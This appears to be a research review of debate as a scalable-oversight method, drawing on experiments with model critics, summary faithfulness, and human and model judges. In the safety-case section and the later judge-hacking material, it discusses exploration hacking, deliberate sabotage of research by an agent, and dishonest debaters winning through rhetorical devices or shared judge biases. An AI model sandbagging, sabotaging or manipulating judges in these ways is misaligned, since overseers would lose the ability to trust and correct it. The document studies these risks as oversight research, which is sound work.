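Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming questions, where they were better at finding counterexamples. One question asks for the expected number of steps in a random walk, and the proposer's formula gives 6 for a small case. A weak critic also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to be right for that case. The judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. When a stronger critic calculated 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero. The researchers present this as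 a successful counterexample, but the correct value is 5. The formula does fail on that case, so the judge's verdict was right, but it relied on a wrong number.

These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's, where preliminary debates against a frozen critic did no better than plain RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, whereas Gould and colleagues found that a fixed critic gave nearly all of the benefit. One possible reason for the difference is that best-of-n selection applies much less pressure than training. It chooses among responses the model would already write, one question at a time, so the proposer never learns a trick that works against the same critic on every question. Gould and colleagues suggest that optimising the critic may start to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed one. Their sample is also too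 small to rule out a modest benefit from optimising the critic, and their critics had no private reasoning in which to look for errors before responding.

### What a safety case would need from training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent trained through debate. The agent would do research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection, and the main danger would be that it sabotaged the research. The sketch depends on four claims:

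1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases, ε.
3. The error rate stays below ε in use, because debate and training continue.
4. Errors at that rate are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

If the agent took 1,000 actions and ε were 1%, it would make at most ten errors on average. The fourth claim would then require that ten errors be too few for effective sabotage, even if the agent chose each one to do as much harm as possible. DeepMind's best debate runs still got about a quarter of the problems wrong. Most of those errors were probably honest failures on hard problems, but the sketch doesn't rely on the distinction between honest and deliberate errors.

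To support the first claim, UK AISI would look for diminishing returns from further training. DeepMind's matches between earlier and later versions of its players are evidence of this kind. They show that the players had more or less stopped improving against each other, but a better strategy could still have existed.

Claim 2 depends partly on the theoretical guarantees discussed earlier and partly on the judge. UK AISI expects the judge's random mistakes to average out during training, but not its systematic ones. A preference for long critiques is systematic, and debaters with such a judge become less honest as they get better at the game. DeepMind's researchers noticed one such weakness and removed it with word limits. A safety case would need evidence that no others of similar importance remain, including on tasks without an answer key to reveal them.

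The sketch also needs a guarantee against exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn reward, so that training cannot reinforce them. The runs with misleading prompts don't test this, because those models did try right answers and training reinforced them. UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. One of its suggestions is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward barely falls, the critic probably had no strong objections left to find. But with a judge like those in the mathematics experiments, the reward might fall only because the critic had found a better bluff.

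## Summaries and the faults an opponent can prove

Kenton and colleagues think people need debate most for tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing one value against another. But a summary contains many separate claims and choices. A judge can check some of them as easily as a failing input.

### One summary with three faults

Suppose a model has to summarise this report in three sentences:

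1. From March to August, the council closed Mill Street to cars.
2. It hoped for cleaner air and more trade for the shops.
3. In the two months before the closure, 4,000 people a day walked along the street.
4. During the closure, the figure was 4,600, an increase of 15%.
5. The earlier counts come from January and February, when fewer people go out.
6. Of the 40 shops, 31 took about as much money as a year earlier, five took more and four took less.
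7. Nitrogen dioxide fell by 18% on Mill Street.
8. It rose by 6% on Canal Road, which carried most of the diverted cars.
9. Buses took two minutes longer to cross the centre.
10. The council will decide in October whether to keep the street closed.

The model writes:

> Closing Mill Street to cars increased the number of people walking there by 25%. The air on the street became cleaner, with 18% less nitrogen dioxide. Most shops took about as much money as a year earlier.

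The summary's figure of 25% is wrong. The critic quotes line 4 of the report, and the judge sees that it gives 15%. The proposer could reply only by quoting another line that gives 25%, and there isn't one. The judge doesn't have to read the rest of the report, so the quotation would work just as well if the report had 500 pages. The quotation is a witness, like the pair (-7, 2) for the Java translation. If the summary had given the right figure, the critic would have had no line to quote against it.

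The summary also leaves out the caveat in line 5. The critic can quote the line, and the judge can confirm that none of the three sentences mentions it. But a three-sentence summary of ten lines has to omit something, and this one also omits Canal Road, the buses and the October decision. The judge therefore has to decide whether the caveat matters more than what the summary includes. The critic can make a good argument that more people go out in spring anyway, so the closure may have caused little of the increase. The proposer can reply that residents want the main results and don't care how the council counted. Quoting line 5 doesn't show which of them is right. If the council had asked for every comparison to come with its known weaknesses, the quotation would be enough to prove the summary at fault.

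The last two sentences are true, but the summary's emphasis is misleading. A reader gets two pieces of good news before learning that the shops gained almost nothing. The critic quotes line 2 to show that the council wanted more trade, and the proposer quotes the same line to show that it wanted cleaner air, which it got. Both quotations are genuine, and nothing in the report shows which result should come first, so the judge has no evidence to check that would settle the dispute. The critic could make the same complaint about a summary that began with the shops, and the proposer couldn't disprove that either.

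"Open-ended" therefore applies better to parts of a task than to whole tasks. Even the Java translation had an open-ended part, since running the code could not show whether the company wanted to keep the overflow.

Invented claims are slightly different. If the summary said that shopkeepers welcomed the closure, the critic would have nothing to quote, because the report doesn't mention their opinions. But the critic can challenge the proposer to quote a line that supports the claim. One quotation would answer the challenge, so if the proposer offers none, the judge has good reason to think none exists.

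### Faults that people missed without help

By 2022, language models could already help people find faults in summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to list every fault they could find in short summaries, each about one aspect of a longer text. Some of the workers also saw up to eight critiques written by a model. These workers listed about 50% more faults than those without help. When a model had written the summary, unaided workers found something to criticise in 54% of cases and aided workers in 78%.

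A longer list of faults could contain more false ones. The researchers therefore had people write summaries with a deliberate fault that was hard to spot. Workers found this fault 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The people who had written these summaries judged 71% of the workers' criticisms valid when the workers had the critiques and 73% when they didn't. So the critiques helped workers find more real faults, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

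Most of the model's critiques were about something the summary had left out, and the largest increase was in minor faults. Two workers who compared a pair of critiques agreed on the better one about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. Debate assumes that a critique is easier to judge than the answer it criticises. This result does not support that assumption for summaries, although it measures only how often people agreed, not how often they were right.

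Saunders and colleagues also found that the model could detect faults it did not put into words. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary had a fault. The other used its written critiques, with people checking whether each critique was valid and how serious the fault was. The model's estimates led to better choices than its critiques did, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The model may have learned, for example, to recognise a careless writer's style, which is evidence about quality but not a fault that a critic can name. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was withholding faults it could have described.

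In the experiment, no opponent answered the critiques, and the workers listed faults instead of choosing a winner. The results therefore show that a critic can help, but they do not show that a debate would help more.

### Debates about whether the source supports a summary

A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it. Under this definition, the 25% figure is an error, but the order of the sentences is not. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, tested a debate about faithfulness among four copies of Llama 3 70B. Two copies were initially assigned the view that the summary was faithful, and two the view that it was not. They argued for up to three rounds and could switch sides. If they still disagreed, further copies of the model read the arguments and voted.

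Human labels served as the ground truth. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a method catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Meetings | Interviews | CNN news | XSum news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 68.2% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Majority vote over several answers | 69.1% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
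| Debate without assigned views | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
| Debate with assigned views | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

Without assigned views, debate was hardly better than a vote. Assigning views forced half of the copies to look for a fault, and the debates then caught more unfaithful summaries but also rejected more faithful ones.

Koupaee and colleagues don't show that the vote had the same computing budget as the debate. The debate without assigned views partly controls for computation, because it had the same number of copies and the same limit on rounds. But a debate ends as soon as everyone agrees, and copies without assigned views may well agree sooner and use less computation. The experiment also doesn't test a weak judge, since every participant was the same model and could read the whole document.

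The experiment also showed that questions of fact can lack a definite answer. In one summary, Angela Merkel speaks after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source doesn't support this sentence if it means that Trump commented on both, but does if it means that Merkel spoke after his comments and after Brexit. Linguists found ambiguities of this kind in 131 of 770 sentences from the meeting summaries. Their agreement on which sentences were ambiguous was only about 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but rose to 0.73 after two experts reviewed the labels.

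Debate also helped a model recognise ambiguous sentences. With a list of ambiguity types, the model had a balanced accuracy of 59.3%, which rose to 71.4% when it could also read the debates. If both sides can make a sound case, the sentence may have two meanings. Similarly, a debate between two good programmers may show that a task description is unclear.

### Two cases for a human reader

In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used debate to help people check summaries. For each sentence of a summary, one model argued that the source supported it and another argued that it did not. Both cited numbered sentences from the source. A third model checked their arguments and suggested a verdict, and three paid workers then labelled the sentence. The researchers left out rebuttals because they thought longer debates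 would be too much for the workers to read.

Two experts later relabelled 624 of the sentences, discussing each until they agreed. Measured against the experts' labels, the workers had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%. Balanced accuracy was 80.1% in an older dataset, whose workers had seen only one model's opinion. About 95% of the mistakes in the older dataset matched that opinion, so those workers had probably copied it.

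This was not a controlled experiment, because the two datasets contain different summaries and the workers in the newer one also saw a suggested verdict. They may have done better partly because the suggestion they copied was better. A fair test would give similar workers the same sentences, some with one case and some with two.

Min and colleagues also measured what the summaries left out, which the similarity scores for code summaries could not do reliably. They listed key facts for each document, and workers checked whether the summary contained each one. The three workers agreed more closely on this task (0.79) than on whether the source supported a sentence (0.58). That is unsurprising, because looking for a key fact involves comparing two short statements, while checking a sentence may require searching a long document.

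Whether the list contains the right facts is harder to settle. Two experts compared the new lists with lists made by an older method and preferred the new ones 75% of the time, but their agreement with each other was only 0.48. In the Mill Street example, people would agree more readily that the summary omits line 5 than that line 5 belongs on the list.

### When a strict judge prevails

Grading an essay is more open-ended than checking a sentence against its source. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model score 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria. They told one copy to be strict and the other to be lenient. The copies read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores four times, and the researchers averaged the final scores. This multi-agent debate had no separate judge. The table shows averages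 across six models. The error is the root-mean-square difference from human scores, so lower is better.

| Method | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Mean score, essays | Mean score, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 0.64 | 0.68 | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.97 | 0.88 | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Strict and lenient debate | 0.94 | 0.81 | 2.90 | 3.83 |
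| Two neutral judges in debate | 0.73 | 0.69 | 3.25 | 3.96 |

The debate between strict and lenient judges did worse than the single judge, even though it called the model ten times for each text instead of once. Its scores fell well below the midpoint of the scores the two judges gave on their own, so the strict judge had more influence. The debate also ranked the texts less accurately, so the problem was more than a uniform drop in scores. When both judges had neutral instructions, most of the loss disappeared.

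Opposite starting views had helped in the experiment on faithfulness. One possible reason for the difference is that opposite starting views make judges more suspicious. This helps when a single judge misses many faults, as it did in the faithfulness experiment. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the single judge already scored texts lower than people did, so more suspicion moved the scores further from the human ones. An opponent can also support an objection about faithfulness by citing a line in the source, but has much less evidence to cite when objecting to the organisation of an essay.

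Earlier reports were more favourable. According to the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), ChatEval, a system in which several models discuss an answer, improved the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10 to 16% over a single model. Another system added a devil's advocate and beat earlier single-model graders on SummEval, the collection from which Song and colleagues took their summaries. The result therefore depends a good deal on the instructions and on how well the single judge already performs.

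Harsh instructions similarly affect judgements of research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested models on proposals that experts had labelled as sound or unsound. With ordinary instructions, the models recognised about 35% of the unsound proposals and 91% of the sound ones. Aggressive instructions raised recognition of unsound proposals to about 85%, but macro-F1 rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so the models must also have rejected many sound proposals. A critic that objects to everything could likewise cause a judge to reject more proposals of both kinds. An experiment showing that a critic helps would therefore have to count both the unsound proposals it exposes and the sound ones it leads the judge to reject.

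### How to measure success without a test

Researchers can plant an error in a sound summary, for instance by changing 15% to 25%, so that they know of at least one fault a good critic should find. But people plant the faults they can think of, which may differ from those that models make. If a critic finds a real fault that nobody planted, its objection may also be counted as false unless someone reviews it. Planting works poorly for faults of emphasis, because researchers can reorder the sentences but have only their own opinion that the new order is worse.

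Expert labels cover every kind of fault, but experts often disagree. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same material, and their marks overlapped by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, even on the more generous of two measures. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.56. The scores of the best three model judges correlated about as well with the experts' average, at 0.51 to 0.59.

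Disagreement of this size limits what an experiment can detect. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with advanced degrees compared pairs of AI-written research reports, and two of them agreed on the better report only 58% of the time. Suppose each pair has a better report, and each expert independently picks it 70% of the time. Two experts would then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a judge that was always right would match a single expert only 70% of the time. The model judge in that study matched 68% of the individual verdicts, so under these assumptions debate could have raised its score by only about two percentage points, even if it made the judge always right. The study used only ten pairs of reports, so the 68% is uncertain.

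Larger panels of experts average out random disagreement, but they don't correct a mistake that most of the experts share. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes on research ideas from 105 researchers. Its 14 model judges agreed with the experts' preferences between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, and did worst on whether an idea was feasible.

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with a list of narrower questions. *Idea2Plan* (2025) used yes-or-no questions to grade research plans, and two annotators gave the same answer 88.4% of the time. All the model graders wrongly answered yes more often than they wrongly answered no. Rubrics increase agreement partly by settling the difficult choices beforehand. "Does the summary mention that the earlier counts come from winter?" has a clear answer, but somebody first had to decide that the point was important. A rubric misses any fault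 that its questions don't cover, and adding a question such as "Does the most important result come first?" would bring back the original disagreement.

Another approach is to hide the source from the judge, as in the reading experiments, although Elasky and colleagues note that any gain may then come from retrieving evidence rather than from better verification. Hiding the source also makes some faults in summaries harder to judge than they would be in practice. A judge who has seen only a quotation of line 4 can spot the wrong figure, but one who has read only two or three lines can't tell whether the summary reflects the balance of the report. Researchers also still need some other way to know the right verdict, because hiding the source only makes the judge weaker.

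*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses detective stories. Two models read the same story and accuse different suspects, one of whom is guilty. They may interpret the evidence differently but must not invent any. The dispute is about how scattered clues fit together, but researchers know the right answer because the story's author supplied it. The drawback is that the author arranged the clues around one solution, whereas council reports aren't written to have a single correct summary.

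### Scattered evidence and plausible objections

Debate should help more with long, open-ended work than with short problems. A judge who reads a 300-page report may have forgotten a caveat on page 12 by the conclusion on page 290. A critic can put the two passages side by side, so the judge has to compare only a few sentences. The gain should grow with the length of the document, because the critic does more of the searching. The faults that people found only with a model's help in 2022 fit this expectation, and so do the additional errors that the debates about faithfulness caught.

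*Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) describes a system that uses debate for faults that are easy to overlook. Several models separately review a summary of a long document. If at least two raise the same problem, the system accepts it without debate, even if they are both mistaken. If only one does, the reviewers argue about it, using evidence from the document, and then vote. The debate lets the lone reviewer try to convince the others, who can try to show that the objection is mistaken.

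There are also good reasons to expect the opposite. A judge can expose a false objection to a program by running the code, and a false claim about a figure by looking at the line. It has no such check for an objection to emphasis, so it has to go by how plausible the objection sounds. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. In the mathematics training, the critics' quibbles about wording seldom succeeded, perhaps because the judge could often work out the answer itself. It couldn't do the same for the right emphasis in a summary. People may be easier or harder to persuade than models on such points.

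Debate doesn't always help the judge, even when the work contains code. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate had little or no benefit over a lone judge in reviewing research code.

Both expectations could be right about different parts of the same summary. To test this, researchers could plant a wrong figure, an omission and a slanted order in different copies of the same summaries, and leave some copies unchanged. They would measure how often the judge caught each kind of fault and how often the critic persuaded the judge to reject an unchanged copy. A single score for the whole summary would hide an improvement in catching wrong figures if the judge also accepted more false complaints about emphasis.

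The judge could also ignore any objection that doesn't include a quotation contradicting the summary. That would protect good summaries from many false complaints, and the judge would still reject the figure of 25%. But it would always accept the missing caveat and the misleading order. Training with such a judge would encourage a model to get its figures right, but not to stop misleading readers through what it left out or put first.

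## Human judges who cannot look up the facts

A judge who has nothing to check has to go by how convincing each side sounds. This can happen with questions of fact as well as matters of emphasis, if the judge doesn't know the answer and can't look it up. Two studies from October 2026 put people in that position, and their results seem to conflict. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate corrected false beliefs. Gefei Liu and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that verdicts moved toward whichever side used certain rhetorical devices, whether or not it was right.

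### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country only funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. Someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably pick the false one.

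The study had 507 participants. In the main comparison, 92 of them chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again, while 80 others questioned a consultant who argued for one of the statements. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books.

| | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
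|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The best evidence for debate is how judges changed their answers. After a debate, 35% of the judges who had been wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After consultancy, judges abandoned right and wrong answers at roughly the same rate, as they would if they were guessing again. Consultancy did not make judges more accurate, but it raised their average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with 58 to 68.

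The study shows that judges improved (p = 0.028), but it doesn't establish that they ended up better than guessing. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, or 53 of 92 judges, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%. That interval includes the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

The judges' accuracy started below 50% because of how the researchers chose the sample. About half of the judges held a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist. Where one group was too large, the researchers removed some of its responses at random. Judges with the false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and the rest from 61.7% to 70.2%, though neither change is statistically significant by itself. Most of the improvement came from judges who started well below chance and were still wrong more often than right after the debate. A sample with fewer misconceptions would probably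 have improved less.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it. This gain could be due to chance. If it is real, the debate changed what they believed about the topic as a whole.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but a well-informed judge could object that printed tissue is not yet a working organ.

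### Prior beliefs about COVID-19

An earlier experiment tested people on COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges in both groups assessed whether specific claims were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. The models cited sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

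| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant) because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, mainstream judges gave up the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics.

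The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the others at the start. A person's general attitude to the pandemic was a poor guide to whether they would be right about a particular claim. For example, someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The experiment shows that debate can help people whose attitudes differ, but compared with the experiment on unfamiliar science, it is a weaker test of whether debate corrects a specific false belief. The 896 verdicts also came from only 68 people.

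### Model judges that already knew the answers

Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with models as judges. The table shows the results for six models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
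| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

According to the paper's title, humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker models don't. This refers to how accuracy changed, not to how accurate the judges were overall. GPT-5.2 was right far more often than the human judges, and so was Claude Sonnet 4, even after debate had apparently made it less accurate. Most of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could reduce it.

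To imitate people with misconceptions, the researchers also told models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the researchers told each model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence of how easily a model changes its mind.

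### Four ways to sound convincing

The detective stories described earlier are four minor mysteries, such as a missing diamond necklace. Liu and colleagues let the judges read only the debate between the two accusers, not the story.

In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used one of four devices:

- **Anchoring:** it kept returning to the facts it had presented first.
- **Verbosity:** it argued at greater length and added a supporting reason.
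- **Fallacies:** it used faulty reasoning, such as presenting only two possibilities when there were more.
- **Jargon:** it used technical or legal-sounding language.

The debater accusing the real culprit used the device in half of these debates, and the opposing debater used it in the rest. The debater who didn't use it gave the same speeches as in a version of the debate without the device. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

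The share of judges who sided with the first speaker was 66.9% when that speaker used a device and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The average shift toward the side with the device was half of this 17.2-point difference, or 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged each device, and the study can't show whether one works better than another.

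All of the visible change in the averages came from devices used by the second speaker. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker, and giving that speaker a device didn't increase this share. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this pattern may be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to speaking order. However, the order never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could just as well be because the stories in which it spoke first were easier.

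Judges who noticed a device sided with the debater using it less often, but were about as accurate as the others. The 30% who correctly said which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. They named the culprit 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This makes sense because the device was on the truthful side in half the debates, where distrusting that side leads to the wrong suspect. Judges were asked about bias after their verdict, and people may be quicker to call a side biased once they have ruled against it.

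### How the researchers selected the debates

Before any person saw the debates, Liu and colleagues showed them to six models. They kept a debate with a device only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the side using the device and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they regenerated the debate until it passed.

So the 8.6 points measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model. Without this selection, jargon or long speeches would probably have a smaller average effect on people. The selection also makes it harder to say what caused the shift, because something other than its rhetorical device may have made a version that passed more persuasive. The verbose versions included an extra reason, and a judge who gives weight to it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

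Selected rhetoric is more relevant to debate as a training method, though, because training also keeps whatever wins verdicts, over many more attempts and with the actual judge instead of a substitute. For example, a model critic trained by Kenton and colleagues easily swayed a weakened model judge. A debater trained with human judges might find devices that work better than these four. Nobody has tested this, and Liu and colleagues told their models which devices to use.

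### How debate can inform judges and still reward style

Carro and colleagues measured whether judges moved toward the truth when neither side was told to use such devices, while Liu and colleagues measured whether a device changed verdicts regardless of the truth. Both effects can occur in the same debate.

A rough calculation shows how these effects could combine. Suppose the debater with the true answer wins 57.6% of the time, as in the science debates, and the one with the false answer wins 42.4%. Defending the true answer then raises a debater's win rate by about 15 points. If a device adds 8.6 points, training on these verdicts would encourage both honesty and the device. If only the dishonest debater used the device, the honest one would win 49% of the time and lose the advantage of telling the truth. These numbers come from different people and different questions, so the calculation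 only illustrates the sizes involved. Liu and colleagues also had no debates in which both sides used devices, and in those the effects might cancel out.

Their study gives little reason to think that debate helped people solve the mysteries. Even in the plain debates, judges named the culprit only about 51% of the time. But the researchers used the innocent person whom readers of the story suspected most as the false suspect, and they didn't ask judges for an opinion before the debate. So the judges may have learned something from the debate and still been misled by how guilty the false suspect seemed.

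The two studies differ on whether confident judges are more reliable. In the science debates, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the pooled data. In the detective debates, judges who chose one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Someone who wanted to act only on confident verdicts would need to know which kind of question was being debated.

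### What a jury can correct

Combining the verdicts of several unreliable judges may give better results than relying on one. Carro and colleagues placed 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The groups were formed only for the analysis, so their members never met. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement from before to after the debate is statistically significant with both methods, but after the debate the weighted vote was right for only two more groups than the simple majority vote.

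People who read a debate and then discussed it in groups did not become measurably more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, though they became more confident.

Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If the question misleads most people, so that each judge is right only 30% of the time, their majority is right about 22% of the time. A jury can therefore do better than a single judge on most questions and worse on a few.

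Those few questions matter a great deal in a debate that narrows to one disputed point, because a dishonest debater can try to steer it toward a point that people get wrong. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes systematic human error as a weakness of debate and discusses protocol changes that would only partly reduce the problem. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show, according to Carro and colleagues, that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. They also expect larger juries not to help if the members share a bias.

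The results with model juries are broadly consistent with this. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 50.9% of the time before a discussion and 48.1% after it. With seven judges drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed juries also had invented backgrounds, such as a religion and a political party, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds made them better. In juries of identical models, the only judge who was right gave up the correct answer more often than the only judge who was wrong adopted it.

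None of this tests the main worry, because the debaters in these experiments argued for assigned statements and couldn't steer toward a question that misleads the whole jury. A good rhetorical device could have a similar effect, since every juror reads the same speeches. With the numbers from the rough calculation above, a vote of three independent judges would raise the honest debater's win rate from 57.6% to about 61%. If the device had already lowered that rate to 49%, a vote would lower it slightly further.

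### If the judge could look up one fact

Many of the debates about science would probably end quickly if the judge could look something up. The debaters had to argue in line with the general belief behind their statement, so the dishonest one often had to deny a well-known fact. For example, an encyclopedia would settle a disagreement in the first round of the supersonic debate, where the two sides write without seeing each other's speech. One side points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other argues, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The experiments with hidden stories, such as the one by Khan and colleagues, gave judges a limited check of this kind through verified quotations.

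However, a judge with an encyclopedia might not need the debate, because they could look up the 1970s ban directly. To find out what the debaters contribute, researchers could give one group of judges a single search after a debate and another group a single search without a debate. If the first group did better, this would suggest the debaters had helped them choose what to search for.

Looking up facts would settle less in the COVID-19 debates. A judge could open a cited article and see whether it supports what the debater said. But Rahman and colleagues found that the debaters' most common strategy was to present conflicting evidence. Two model raters both detected this strategy in about 67% of cases. If both sides cite real studies, confirming the citations doesn't show which study deserves more weight.

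In the detective debates, the facts were already reliable because neither side could invent any. What a judge needed was to recognise which fact mattered. The researchers sorted 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for the rest (86 of 186). This suggests that pointing judges toward such evidence might help, but the finding depends heavily on one story:

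| Story | Cited physical evidence | Gave another reason |
|---|---|---|
| The missing necklace | 29 of 34 right | 4 of 16 right |
| The missing quarterback | 12 of 19 right | 31 of 41 right |

In the other two stories, only three judges cited physical evidence. Judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the debater using a rhetorical device 69% of the time.

Contradictions may offer better protection. In the quarterback story, the boy's mother says that he left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but his friends have seen it in his locker. A debater who quotes both passages proves that something she said is false, much as a failing input refutes a claim about a program. The nine judges who based their verdict mainly on a contradiction all had this story, and all named the culprit. Eight of them had read a debate in which one debater used a device, and only two sided with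 that debater. Nine people are too few to establish much, especially as most judges solved this story anyway.

A judge could not settle the necklace story by looking up a fact, because the story contained evidence against both the culprit and an innocent colonel. The culprit's pointed heels left dents in the carpet, and the colonel's baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide a necklace. One judge found the pockets more convincing and chose the colonel, whose accuser had used the verbose style.
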